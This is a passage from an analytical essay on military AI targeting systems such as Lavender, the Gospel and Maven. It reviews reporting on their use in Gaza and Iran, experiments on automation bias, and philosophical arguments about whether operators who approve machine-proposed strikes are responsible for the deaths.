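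Lowering the threshold adds militants to the list, but also people who merely resemble them. Sylvia (2025) argues that, with an accurate system, a high threshold would reduce the risk of killing civilians by mistake, while a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold, because their superiors were shouting at them for more. He said the military also broadened its definition of a Hamas operative at times, and the program then began to list police officers and civil defence staff. The length of the list kept changing and peaked at 37,000 people.

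Mistakes are hard to avoid when a program searches a whole population for a small group. According to +972 Magazine's earlier investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, or 1.3 per cent of the residents. A program that wrongly flagged one in a hundred of the other residents would list more than 22,000 people who did not belong to Hamas. Lavender's list at its peak was also longer than Hamas's estimated membership, though members of Islamic Jihad may account for some of the difference.

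### What the reviewer checked

In earlier wars, the officers said, the military bombed a man in his home only if he was a senior commander. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence of the man's rank and find out where he lived and when he was there. After 7 October the military decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, and its staff could not investigate tens of thousands of people this way.

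According to the officers, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that it had correctly identified 90 per cent as affiliated with Hamas. The military then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why someone was on them.

The officers said that for junior suspects, the only remaining check on identity was confirming that the person was male, because the armed wings have no women. B. said he could tell this from a voice, spent about 20 seconds on each target, and did dozens a day. He described himself as having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

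The check could catch few of the mistakes he described. He said most of them happened because a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man, all of whom would pass the check because they were male.

The officers then fed names into tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", which sent an alert when a person appeared to have entered his family's home. One source said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, which he later considered a serious decision.

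Before a strike, officers also had to consider how many civilians it might kill. One source put the limit for a junior target in the first weeks at 20 civilians, and another at 15. B. said the limit fell to five after a week, making it hard to attack a man whose whole family was at home, but then rose again. Three sources said the military used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save more expensive ones. The unguided bombs usually destroyed the whole house.

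By the time B. began his twenty seconds of review, other people had decided who counted as a militant, how high a score was enough and how many bystanders a strike could kill. He could have asked for more evidence about a particular man, but he says nobody required him to.

B. defended the program, saying he trusted statistics more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He said everyone there, himself included, had lost people on 7 October. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." The Conversation cites the first of these quoted sentences from the Guardian's report.

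His reasoning is close to Arkin's argument that robots could behave better than angry soldiers. But the officers also described anger among the people who used the program and set its rules. B. called the early atmosphere "painful and vindictive", and another source, D., thought the policy on civilian casualties had "an element of revenge". A program without emotions does not keep anger out of targeting if angry people choose the threshold and decide how many deaths to accept. B. may also have used "easier" to mean either that the program made it easier to choose targets fairly or that it made the deaths easier to approve.

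### The Gospel

Israeli officials have spoken more openly about the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew. Human Rights Watch (2024) says it produces lists of buildings and other structures to attack, whereas Lavender rates people. The Jerusalem Post's summary of the Washington Post report describes it more broadly, as an umbrella system that took in estimates from various algorithms and that analysts could query.

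In November 2023 the military announced that the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, had said in an earlier interview that its target-producing machine generated 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, whereas staff had at times produced 50 a year there. A source who worked in the new targeting division said its staff followed a checklist and were judged by how many targets they produced. A former intelligence officer said a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend much time on it.

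The supply of targets matters even if each one is as reliable as before. Intelligence sources told +972 that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of targets of military value after striking 100 to 200 a day for ten days to three weeks. In the first 35 days of the new war it struck 15,000, or almost 430 a day. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) put the total at more than 22,000 by mid-December. If the Gospel helped to end the shortage, it also helped to remove a practical limit on the bombing. OPB reports the military's claim that the system reduced civilian casualties, but even if each strike was safer, total deaths could still rise if the system made many more strikes possible.

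### The Israeli military's account

In a statement to the Guardian, the military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and, as quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), said it was not a list of "confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It told +972 that an analyst must independently examine each target and verify that it is legitimate. Schrader's *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets* (2024) reports that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, said independent analysis is followed by approval from an intelligence officer and a field commander.

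In its longer account, the IDF (2024) describes both programs as tools for processing intelligence and disputes media reports that they select targets autonomously. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, quoted in Opinio Juris, support part of this account. They say the programs work only at a very preliminary stage, before legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers review the recommendations in a "target room".

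Some of this is compatible with the officers' accounts. They did not claim that Lavender launched strikes by itself, and +972 Magazine later stressed that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons. In this report's terms, Lavender and the Gospel are decision-support systems. The rules may also have required an independent examination, and officers under pressure may have reduced it to a few seconds.

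The two sides contradict each other on whether Lavender predicted who was a militant. The officers' claim that it did has better support, because the Washington Post's sources also described a score for likely membership. Col. Yoav's slides showed a similar program that learned the features of known Hamas operatives and rated other Palestinians by how closely they resembled those operatives.

It is harder to judge how thoroughly people checked the results. Human Rights Watch says in its release *Gaza* that it could not document when and where the military used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The officers' accounts also do not fully agree. They said that the military began adopting Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks into the war, but one of them, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. If both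 are right, officers may have approved junior targets almost automatically for only a short time. Only B. gave the figure of twenty seconds, though others also described a cursory check.

### How long would proper checking take?

Reviewing all 37,000 entries at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. The following table compares that pace with slower ones, assuming that reviewers work without a break and review each entry once.

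| Time per entry | Hours for 37,000 entries | People needed to finish in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | about 206 | about 5 |
| 2 minutes | about 1,233 | about 31 |
| 20 minutes | about 12,333 | about 308 |

Even the slowest of these reviews looks possible for a large army, at least over several weeks. It would have delayed strikes and taken analysts away from other work, but the officers' accounts suggest that lack of time was not the only reason they hurried. If B. approved 90 targets in a day, the checks took him half an hour. We do not know what else he had to do, but another intelligence source said it was not worth an officer's time to check a junior militant. On that account, a short review partly reflected a judgement about how much care such a person's death deserved.

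More time might not have helped reviewers much if they had looked only at the program's output. They would have needed evidence that could show it was wrong, such as evidence of who was using the phone. Even then, automation bias might still have kept them from disagreeing with the program.

At the reported error rate of 10 per cent, a list of 37,000 would contain 3,700 wrong entries. The legal analysis from the Lieber Institute similarly concludes that the program may have misidentified thousands of civilians as members of Hamas.

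This figure is rough. If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent because of sampling error alone, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on the full list. The rate would also probably rise if the military lowered the threshold after the check. The check reportedly tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its armed wing, so a policeman employed by Hamas might have counted as a correct result.

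The 37,000 people on the list were potential targets, and before an attack the military still had to locate the person and approve the expected civilian deaths. The 15,000 targets struck in the first 35 days also included tunnels, weapons stores and high-rise buildings. These figures therefore do not show that Israel killed 3,700 people by mistake. They also do not give an upper limit on civilian deaths, since a strike on a correctly identified man could also kill his family.

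### Maven and the war with Iran

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the military. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. The newer system combines satellite images, video and other intelligence on a shared map, where staff can review possible targets and pass them on for approval.

American officials said in 2024 that such software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. The strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

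Maven has since gained a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can summarise documents and answer questions. During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, press reports based on unnamed sources identified the model as Anthropic's Claude and said that Maven had helped to suggest and prioritise targets. The reports did not show how much of this the language model did. It could have drafted a summary for an analyst without choosing a target, but a fluent summary could still influence how the analyst judged the evidence.

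US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, said that it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, but the decision on each target could have taken longer, because many people can review targets at the same time and planners may have prepared some strikes long before the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the command, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, while people would always make the final decision to shoot. He did not say how long people spent on each target.

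Israeli officers also emphasised speed and coordination in this war. In Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, Colonel Rotem Bashi, commander of the military's Matzpen unit, said that everyone from headquarters to soldiers and pilots now used the same system and data. Sharing data can help people coordinate, but it can also spread a mistake to everyone who relies on that data.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' primary school beside a Revolutionary Guards naval compound in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian officials reported more than 150 deaths, most of them children. In March 2026, unnamed American officials told reporters that a preliminary military inquiry had found US forces responsible and that planners had relied on outdated data, which still showed the school as part of the compound.

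Those reports did not establish whether Maven had proposed or ranked the school as a target, whether a language model had handled any of the information, or how carefully anyone had reviewed it. Planners could have made the same mistake with a paper map. If the officials' account is right, someone might have prevented the strike by checking the record's age and looking at a recent satellite image. A reviewer can do that only if the system shows the age of its data and commanders allow enough time to check.

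## What does a machine's recommendation do to judgement and the sense of responsibility?

A reviewer who has plenty of time and can see how old a record is may still accept a bad target because a machine proposed it. Psychologists have tested how readily people do this, mostly with students, cadets and paid volunteers in simulations. Some researchers also asked people how responsible they felt for their decisions, and others asked onlookers whom they blamed when a machine's mistake killed someone.

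Responsibility depends on what a person knew and controlled, so neither feelings nor public opinion can settle who is responsible. Both can be mistaken. Eatherly seems to have felt far more guilt over Hiroshima than his part in it warranted, and onlookers sometimes blame the wrong person. Even if people feel less responsible after taking a machine's advice, it takes a further argument to show that they are less responsible.

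### A robot that guessed

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Volunteers played a drone operator and saw eight grey images one after another, each for about two-thirds of a second. Each image carried a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteers had to say which symbol it had carried. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

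After the player answered, a robot gave its opinion. The player then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Players did not know that the robot was guessing. It disagreed with them in half of the 12 rounds, regardless of whether they were right.

| | University experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
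| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the online experiment, players who heard the robot disagree did worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than the same figure on a screen, and a plain machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box still changed people's identifications 65.1 per cent of the time. A bare list of names like the officer's might be persuasive too.

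Players had some reason to give way to the robot. In the university experiment, those who changed their answers had been only about 49 per cent confident in them, while those who held firm had been about 66 per cent confident. Online players also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and deferring makes sense for anyone who believes that. They were wrong to believe it, because the robot had told them it was fallible and they had seen no evidence that it was any good. But the researchers never told them which answers were right, so they could not find out that it was useless.

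The officer might have better grounds for deferring to her software if she has heard that it is right 90 per cent of the time. It then makes sense for her to trust it when she knows nothing else about a man, but that trust could stop her from looking for evidence that would identify the cases it gets wrong.

The reversals in the table include missiles withheld as well as missiles fired, because players who first saw enemies and then deferred to the robot usually called off the strike. In both experiments, players were less willing to change their minds when they had first seen civilians than when they had first seen enemies. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people were reluctant to kill even in a simulation. If so, concern for civilians reduced the robot's influence but did not remove it.

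Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task was nothing like real target identification, and they did not recruit people with military expertise. Players also relied on their memory of a brief flash, which would make almost anyone unsure. But they could not go back and check the evidence, a limit they shared with the officer, who cannot tell from an entry on her screen who is carrying the phone.

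The researchers suggest making people think before they see a recommendation, or showing it only if they ask for it. In an experiment on planning healthy meals, similar measures reduced overtrust. Nobody knows yet whether they would work for someone choosing whom to kill, but asking the officer to write down her own view of the evidence before she sees the software's ranking would require little more than time.

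### Planes, cadets and the public

People may defer less when they can check an answer for themselves. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had ten seconds, or seven in the harder rounds. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.

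They did so in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure is not directly comparable with those from Holbrook's experiments, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. People who had identified every practice plane correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got them all wrong.

The main finding was that people with some background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. Their chance of doing so was 25 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

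But someone who corrects an error because an adviser pointed it out has used the advice well, so a low rate of switching could reflect either good judgement or stubbornness. Among people who had done badly in practice, the researchers found that those who knew more about AI were more often right to follow it or ignore it, which is some sign of better judgement.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where everyone could see enough of the plane to identify it, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public sample. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting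 for practice scores and other differences, the estimates were about 8 and 18 per cent. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whereas the public sample was about equally likely to do so for either.

This comparison between West Point cadets and the public is the best evidence so far that future officers may resist bad advice better than civilians do. It does not show that training made the difference, although West Point teaches its cadets about AI. The public took part in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice planes right against the public's 52 per cent. The comparison rests on only 20 occasions when a cadet followed wrong advice.

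Cadets and civilians apparently rejected correct advice about equally often, in about 44 and 45 per cent of trials respectively. These figures probably exaggerate their distrust, because they seem to include trials in which cadets already had the right answer and kept it, without rejecting the advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of those rounds, we would expect about 524 trials with advice in total, which is close to the 516 the paper counts.

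Too little trust in a machine can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues point out that the combat system on the *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew did not believe it and shot the plane down. An army that trained its officers to overrule their software whenever they felt uneasy might replace one kind of mistake with another.

*Robots in the moral loop* describes a field study in which participants made ethical decisions in a military setting with advice from either a robot or a human. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and none of those advised by the robot reported following it blindly. But people's reports of their own reasons are weak evidence of what influenced them. Participants may also have distrusted the robot's moral advice while still being willing to believe it about facts, such as who is in a house. An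 operator who accepts a wrong identification may never consider the moral question.

### Orders, advice and the feeling of control

People who harm others under orders tend to feel less responsible for it, as Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments found in the 1960s. Asking people directly how responsible they feel invites flattering answers, so researchers also use an indirect measure. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* explains that the time between a movement and a sound that follows it seems shorter to people when the movement is deliberate, such as pressing a key, than when it is involuntary. Researchers treat a shorter perceived interval as a sign of a stronger *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects.

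The psychologist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues used this measure with volunteers who could give another person a painful electric shock. When the experimenter ordered the shock, the volunteers judged the interval to be longer than when they chose for themselves, which suggests they felt less in control. *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* cites this work alongside Milgram's. In a later brain-scanning study, Caspar's group found that regions which normally respond to other people's pain were less active when volunteers gave a shock under orders than when they chose to.

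*Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* applied these methods to officer cadets, who could refuse the order. In one part of the experiment, they pressed a key to obey or disobey and estimated the delay before a tone sounded. In another, they watched a video of the victim's hand while it did or did not receive the shock. The method captures something a questionnaire would miss, but an estimate of a fraction of a second is only indirect evidence of how someone judges responsibility. Weaker brain activity does not prove indifference, and giving a consenting stranger a mild shock is very different from launching a missile.

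An officer may decline a recommendation, unlike an order. But a machine can weaken people's feeling of control when it tells them what to do. *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency* reports an experiment in which people either chose which of four keys to press or followed instructions from a person or a humanoid robot. Their time estimates indicated a stronger sense of agency when they chose for themselves.

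*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino et al., 2025) comes closest to the officer's situation. Cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk to bystanders. They worked without AI in one block of trials, with an aggressive AI in another and with a cautious AI in a third. Some trials were morally difficult, and in those the AI influenced what the cadets decided.

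The cadets said they felt less responsible when they worked with either AI. Since this happened even with the cautious one, they were not merely looking for an excuse after a machine had urged them to attack. The indirect measure varied instead with moral difficulty. It showed a stronger sense of agency in the difficult trials than in the easy ones, so hard choices seem to have made the cadets feel more in control of their actions.

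The cadets were not obviously wrong to claim less responsibility. If someone asks how responsible you feel after a joint decision, you might reasonably take the question to be about your share of the causal work, and give a lower number because you had help. You might also give a lower number because you would rather not be blamed, and a rating does not distinguish between these reasons. The study also used a simulation, so the cadets knew that no one would die whatever they chose.

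### When only one button works

Software can also remove options that it classifies as dangerous, which might make people safer but leave them little to decide. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this with 274 online volunteers who watched over a simulated, unarmed delivery drone. When the drone got into trouble, for instance in bad weather, six possible actions appeared on the screen, and volunteers had up to seven seconds to select one or reject them all. For some groups, the software greyed out all but four, two or one of the actions. In the last of the ten rounds, every action led to a crash, so that everyone had a failure to think about when they answered questions about responsibility.

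Volunteers with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than all the others. They also felt they had done less to cause it and had understood the situation less well. But those with two actions available felt about as responsible as those with six. The single-action group made the best decisions, because in the first nine rounds the software always left them the right action.

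Faas and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether people also changed how much responsibility they assigned to the AI. In their summary they report no change, but their results include a difference between the group with one option and the group with six. Their volunteers were not experienced drone operators, and nothing real was at stake.

An officer who can only approve or reject a strike can still change the outcome, though her position is rather like that of someone with a single button. If she rejects an entry, the man stays alive, at least until someone else looks at it. In the drone study, rejecting every action did nothing to save the drone, which is probably why people did so in fewer than 2 per cent of their decisions. If the officer's superiors demand a quota of targets, she may feel that she has no real choice, but her refusal would still keep the man alive for the time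 being.

The volunteers with a single button were partly right to feel less responsible, because they had less control. Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering *pseudo-choices*, options that appear on the screen but could not prevent the harm. An army could add such options to make its operators feel responsible without giving them any more influence over who dies.

### Whom onlookers blame

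Outsiders may judge an operator differently from how she judges herself. *In the loop, out of sync* presented members of the public with a hospital scenario rather than a military one. An AI system that decides which patients need urgent care wrongly gives one a low priority, and that patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

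In the first experiment, 260 people read that the nurse had to approve each decision, could step in when necessary, or took no part once the system was running. They judged the nurse almost identically in the first two cases. When the nurse took no part, ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board changed considerably, presumably because people saw little reason to blame a nurse who wasn't involved. Ratings of the AI hardly changed. If people think about weapons in the same way, they would blame an operator who failed to stop a strike about as much as one who approved it.

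The second experiment, with 520 people, varied how well the hospital had designed the system. It used two conditions for meaningful human control that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed. A system must respond to the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do, where it fails and what effects it is likely to have. When the hospital's system did not meet these conditions, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more but judged the nurse no more leniently.

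Operators therefore can't count on a poorly designed system to excuse them in the eyes of the public. *Who is controlling whom?*, an article on AI in security, warns that people who keep the final decision may become "moral scapegoats" for a machine's mistakes. It suggests having AI check human decisions instead, which would keep a person as the main actor where lives are at stake. An officer might at least think again if a program flagged possible errors in her own choice of target, whereas she only has to agree when the program supplies the target.

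The hospital study's findings may not carry over to war, because the nurse was trying to save the patient, while the officer intends to kill the man on her screen. People may judge the officer more harshly for a mistake, or less harshly if they think mistakes are unavoidable in war. Even in the hospital case, participants knew from the story that the death was preventable, which the nurse might not have known at the time, so their agreement about whom to blame cannot show that the blame was deserved.

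### Shielded, distanced or entangled?

Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, argues that an operator may become so closely bound up with a machine that he feels responsible for what it does, even when it acts without his approval. Alexander, a US Navy officer, calls this *moral enmeshment* and thinks it could injure operators morally, especially if the machine kills people whom the laws of war protect. Alexander argues that this possibility is overlooked both by writers who think autonomous weapons would protect soldiers from moral injury, because fewer people would have to kill, and by those who fear that machines will distance operators from the deaths they cause and leave them indifferent.

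Alexander begins with the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who argued that people and their tools act together as a "collective". In Latour's example, when a chimpanzee uses a stick to reach a banana, the chimpanzee and the stick reach it together. Alexander compares this to a Marine and his rifle. A Marine cannot control a bullet once he has fired it, but he does not blame the bullet for where it lands.

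Latour's idea may describe joint action well, but it does not predict how anyone will feel, since it applies equally to an operator who is untroubled. Alexander accepts that the theory is open to challenge, and his comparison with a Marine company commander is more persuasive. The commander cannot control each of his Marines once he has sent them out, but he may still feel a heavy burden if one of them commits a war crime. Someone who releases an autonomous weapon might feel the same, since he also chose to send it.

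Alexander's other evidence comes from bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan. Soldiers named their robots, held something like funerals for destroyed ones, and occasionally risked their lives to protect them. This shows that soldiers can grieve for a robot, but not that they would feel guilty about what it did. Alexander also cites research by Victoria Groom and colleagues which found that people treat autonomous robots much as they treat other people, whereas a robot they control remotely may feel like part of themselves. This weakens his argument, because if an autonomous weapon seems like another person, its operator may find it easier to think of the killing as someone else's act.

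Alexander's argument is stronger when he turns to Williams's lorry driver, who feels terrible about a death that was not his fault. Alexander imagines the owner of a self-driving car riding in it as a passenger when it kills a pedestrian. The owner would probably feel regret, even though the car was driving. This relies only on the ordinary fact that people mind having had a part in someone's death, not on a theory about people merging with machines. The officer had a larger part than the passenger, because she approved the strike.

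No one has yet tested Alexander's prediction. He relies on studies of drone crews, who made their own decisions to fire, so they do not settle how people would feel about a machine's decisions. He also cites the philosopher Jai Galliott's suggestion that operators might suffer moral injury because a machine had taken away their ability to prevent an unjust killing. If that happened, more automation could increase operators' distress as it reduced their control.

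Alexander's view is compatible with the finding that people feel less responsible when a machine advises them, because the experiments asked people how they felt during or soon after a simulation, whereas moral injury may appear years later. An operator might approve a strike on a machine's advice and feel very little, then read the names of the dead long afterwards and find it hard to live with what he did. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to follow operators for years and record both what the operators learned about their strikes and how they felt.

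Even then, we could not judge how much blame an operator deserved by how much he suffered. An operator who checked a target carefully might blame himself for an error nobody could have caught, while a careless one might tell himself that the machine had decided.

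## Is an operator who approves a machine's target without concern responsible for the death?

An operator who approves a machine's target without caring who dies is normally responsible for the death, and she can also be blamed for her indifference. If the target was a mistake, her best defence is that she could not have discovered this because she saw too little of the evidence or had too little time. Whether that defence works depends on what she knew and could do, regardless of how she felt.

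### Four operators and a baker

Suppose a targeting program puts a militant at the top of its list because his phone keeps moving between two known meeting places. But he sold the phone a month ago to a baker who delivers bread to both. Suppose also that four operators each receive this entry and have five minutes to decide whether to approve the target.

Ruth listens to the recent calls and watches the drone video. The sound is too poor to identify the speaker and nothing in the video looks wrong, so she approves the strike, feeling sick about it. Daniel makes the same checks with the same result, approves the strike and goes calmly to lunch. Nora dreads killing people and can't bear to look at them beforehand, so she approves the strike with shaking hands, without opening the calls or the video. Felix also approves it without opening them, but he feels nothing. The baker dies whichever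 of them is on duty.

All four knew their approval would kill a man and could have refused, so they all have to answer for his death. Ruth and Daniel have a much better defense than the other two. They resemble a president in Guerrero's *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007), who consults every expert she can find before signing a law that turns out to do more harm than good. Guerrero thinks the president is not to blame, because her ignorance was not her fault.

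Philosophers disagree about when ignorance is a person's fault. As Wieland (2020) explains in *Ethics of ignorance*, *volitionists* blame people for ignorance only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better. *Attributionists* blame them whenever the ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern, which is the quality-of-will view applied to ignorance. *Capacitarians*, such as Rudy in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, ask whether the person could and should have known better.

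| Who is to blame for the baker's death? | Ruth (checked, anguished) | Daniel (checked, calm) | Nora (did not check, anguished) | Felix (did not check, calm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition claim, if a killer must feel something at the time | No, because she checked | No, because he felt nothing | Possibly | No, because he felt nothing |
| Volitionists | No | No | Yes, if she knew she ought to check | Only if he knew he ought to check |
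| Quality-of-will theorists | No | No | Yes, unless her dread counts as enough regard | Yes |
| Capacitarians | No | No | Yes, if a check could have revealed the mistake | Yes, if a check could have revealed the mistake |

If the condition claim requires actual feeling, Felix's coldness frees him from blame, which is hard to believe. If it requires only the ability to feel, it does not distinguish between the four, assuming they all have that ability.

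Volitionists have a related problem, because they might blame Nora and excuse Felix, even though he cares less. Nora's dread suggests she knew there was something she ought to look at, whereas this may never have occurred to Felix. Quality-of-will theorists avoid this result. They can also say that Nora's dread was mostly for herself, since she avoided seeing the man even though that meant not finding out who he was.

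Ruth and Daniel differ only in what they feel, and the strict condition claim is the only one of these views that distinguishes them. All of the views can distinguish Daniel from Felix, who are equally calm but differ in diligence, so the argument so far supports judging operators by their diligence rather than their feelings.

But suppose Daniel checks only because the software records which files he opens. He is still not to blame for failing to find out about the baker, since he looked where he should have. But he deserves no credit for caring, and his checking will go no further than the record requires. If he noticed trays of bread in the video but the form had no box for them, he might approve the strike anyway. Concern matters here because it makes a reviewer follow up on something nobody told him to look for, and he can have that kind of concern without feeling distress.

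Guerrero counts people as culpably ignorant only if their ignorance resulted from something they wrongly did or failed to do. Nora and Felix would probably have remained ignorant even if they had checked properly, since Ruth and Daniel checked and found nothing. We can still blame Nora and Felix for risking a man's life. They are like a drunk driver who hits someone running out from behind a van, when a sober driver would have hit him too. The driver is to blame for driving drunk, but people could reasonably disagree about whether he is to blame for the death. If the file had contained a note that the phone had changed hands, there would be much less room for disagreement, because reading it would have saved the baker.

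### When ignorance is no excuse

Felix may protest that he did not know he was killing a baker. Guerrero holds that a person acts *from* ignorance only if he would have acted differently had he known the truth. If Felix would have rejected the strike, his ignorance at least explains why he approved it. But if he would have approved it anyway to finish his shift, he acted from callous indifference, and his ignorance is irrelevant.

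Most operators would spare a man they knew to be a baker, so the question is usually whether they are to blame for not knowing. Guerrero describes a dogsitter who has read Descartes and believes that dogs are machines that feel no pain, although science magazines on his coffee table contradict this. He keeps rolling a heavy wheelbarrow over a sleeping dog's tail to avoid a slightly longer walk, even though the dog appears to be in great pain. Guerrero thinks that, on any plausible account, the dogsitter is to blame for his ignorance. An operator who could open the evidence with one click but doesn't is in much the same position.

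Sometimes the fault lies in an earlier choice. Goodrich (2023), in *In Defense of Moderation*, describes Anne, a lifeguard who pulls a drowning infant from a pool and performs standard resuscitation. The infant dies because infants need a different procedure. Anne never learned it because she left her training early to smoke, knowing that she might miss something important. She does her best at the poolside, and extra care at that moment would not help. Philosophers use the term *tracing* for locating blame in an earlier choice, as they do with Hart's drunken sea captain. An operator who skipped the session on what the program's scores mean could likewise do her best with an entry and still be to blame for misreading it.

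If the operator skipped the session because a colleague told her it was pointless, volitionists have to ask whether she was at fault for believing him, and so on back to a moment when she knowingly did wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, their argument implies that people are to blame only for acts they believed were wrong at the time, or for the results of those acts. Such acts may be rare, so volitionists accept that much ordinary blame is mistaken. On their view, an army could shield its operators from blame by never telling them what they ought to check, though anyone who deliberately did this would be to blame.

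Their opponents stop the search earlier. William FitzPatrick's example is Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are merely aggressive. FitzPatrick would blame him if he stayed ignorant through arrogance, laziness or a similar vice, even if he never recognized it as a vice. *Tracing the Epistemic Condition* explores whether philosophers can do without tracing and treat such cases as recklessness or negligence instead. Anne, for instance, was already reckless when she walked out of her training.

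People who care can also be at fault. In a case by George Sher, a mother, Alessandra, leaves the family dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. Distracted by a long dispute with the school, she forgets the dog and later finds it unconscious. Similarly, an operator might care a great deal about the people on her list and, eleven hours into a shift, forget a morning message that a phone had changed hands. Capacitarians would blame her because she was able to remember. Levy and Talbert suspect that people blame those who forget mainly because they wrongly assume that forgetting shows a lack of care. Either way, a commander who keeps people at their screens for eleven hours should expect them to forget things.

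Carelessness can also grow from habit. *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (Timpe, 2011) quotes a passage about a man whose act followed inevitably from his character. According to the passage, he is responsible for the act if his own past choices made him that kind of man. An operator who opened every file in her first week and none by her tenth has partly made herself into someone who does not check. If her superiors praised her each time she went faster, they contributed to that change.

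### Opaque scores and short reviews

In *Bad, mad, and cooked*, a chapter on civilian harm caused by people working with AI, Devitt starts from the usual conditions for responsibility, which are knowledge and control. Devitt adds that people with poor information are not to blame unless they kept themselves from getting better information.

An officer who relies on a program that gives a score without reasons may have an excuse, depending on what she knows or has been told about its errors. A doctor may trust a blood test without understanding its chemistry, as long as she knows how often it is wrong and what tends to cause errors. The officer needs similar knowledge about her software, including how old its data are and how often phones change hands. If her superiors assured her that it was almost never wrong, and she had no reason to doubt them, she has an excuse. If she knows that one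 entry in ten is wrong but cannot tell which, she knows she is taking a chance each time she approves one.

Devitt's rule is too lenient on her in that case, because she knows her information is poor and approves the strike anyway. Guerrero argues that people who are unsure how much harm they may do have moral reason to show restraint. Soldiers could not hold fire whenever they are in doubt, since they are seldom certain whom they are shooting at. But not checking is harder to justify when a mistake is more likely and checking is easier.

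In a hypothetical example, a program proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. A hurried reviewer with twenty seconds for each target catches 3 of the 10 mistakes and also rejects 5 per cent of the 90 correct targets, or 4.5 on average. She approves the remaining 92.5, of which 7, or about 7.6 per cent, are wrong. The last column of the table gives the results for a longer review, assumed to catch 8 of the 10 mistakes and reject just as many correct targets.

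| | Approve everything | Twenty-second review | Longer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets approved | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Correct targets approved | 90 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 10% | 7.6% | 2.3% |

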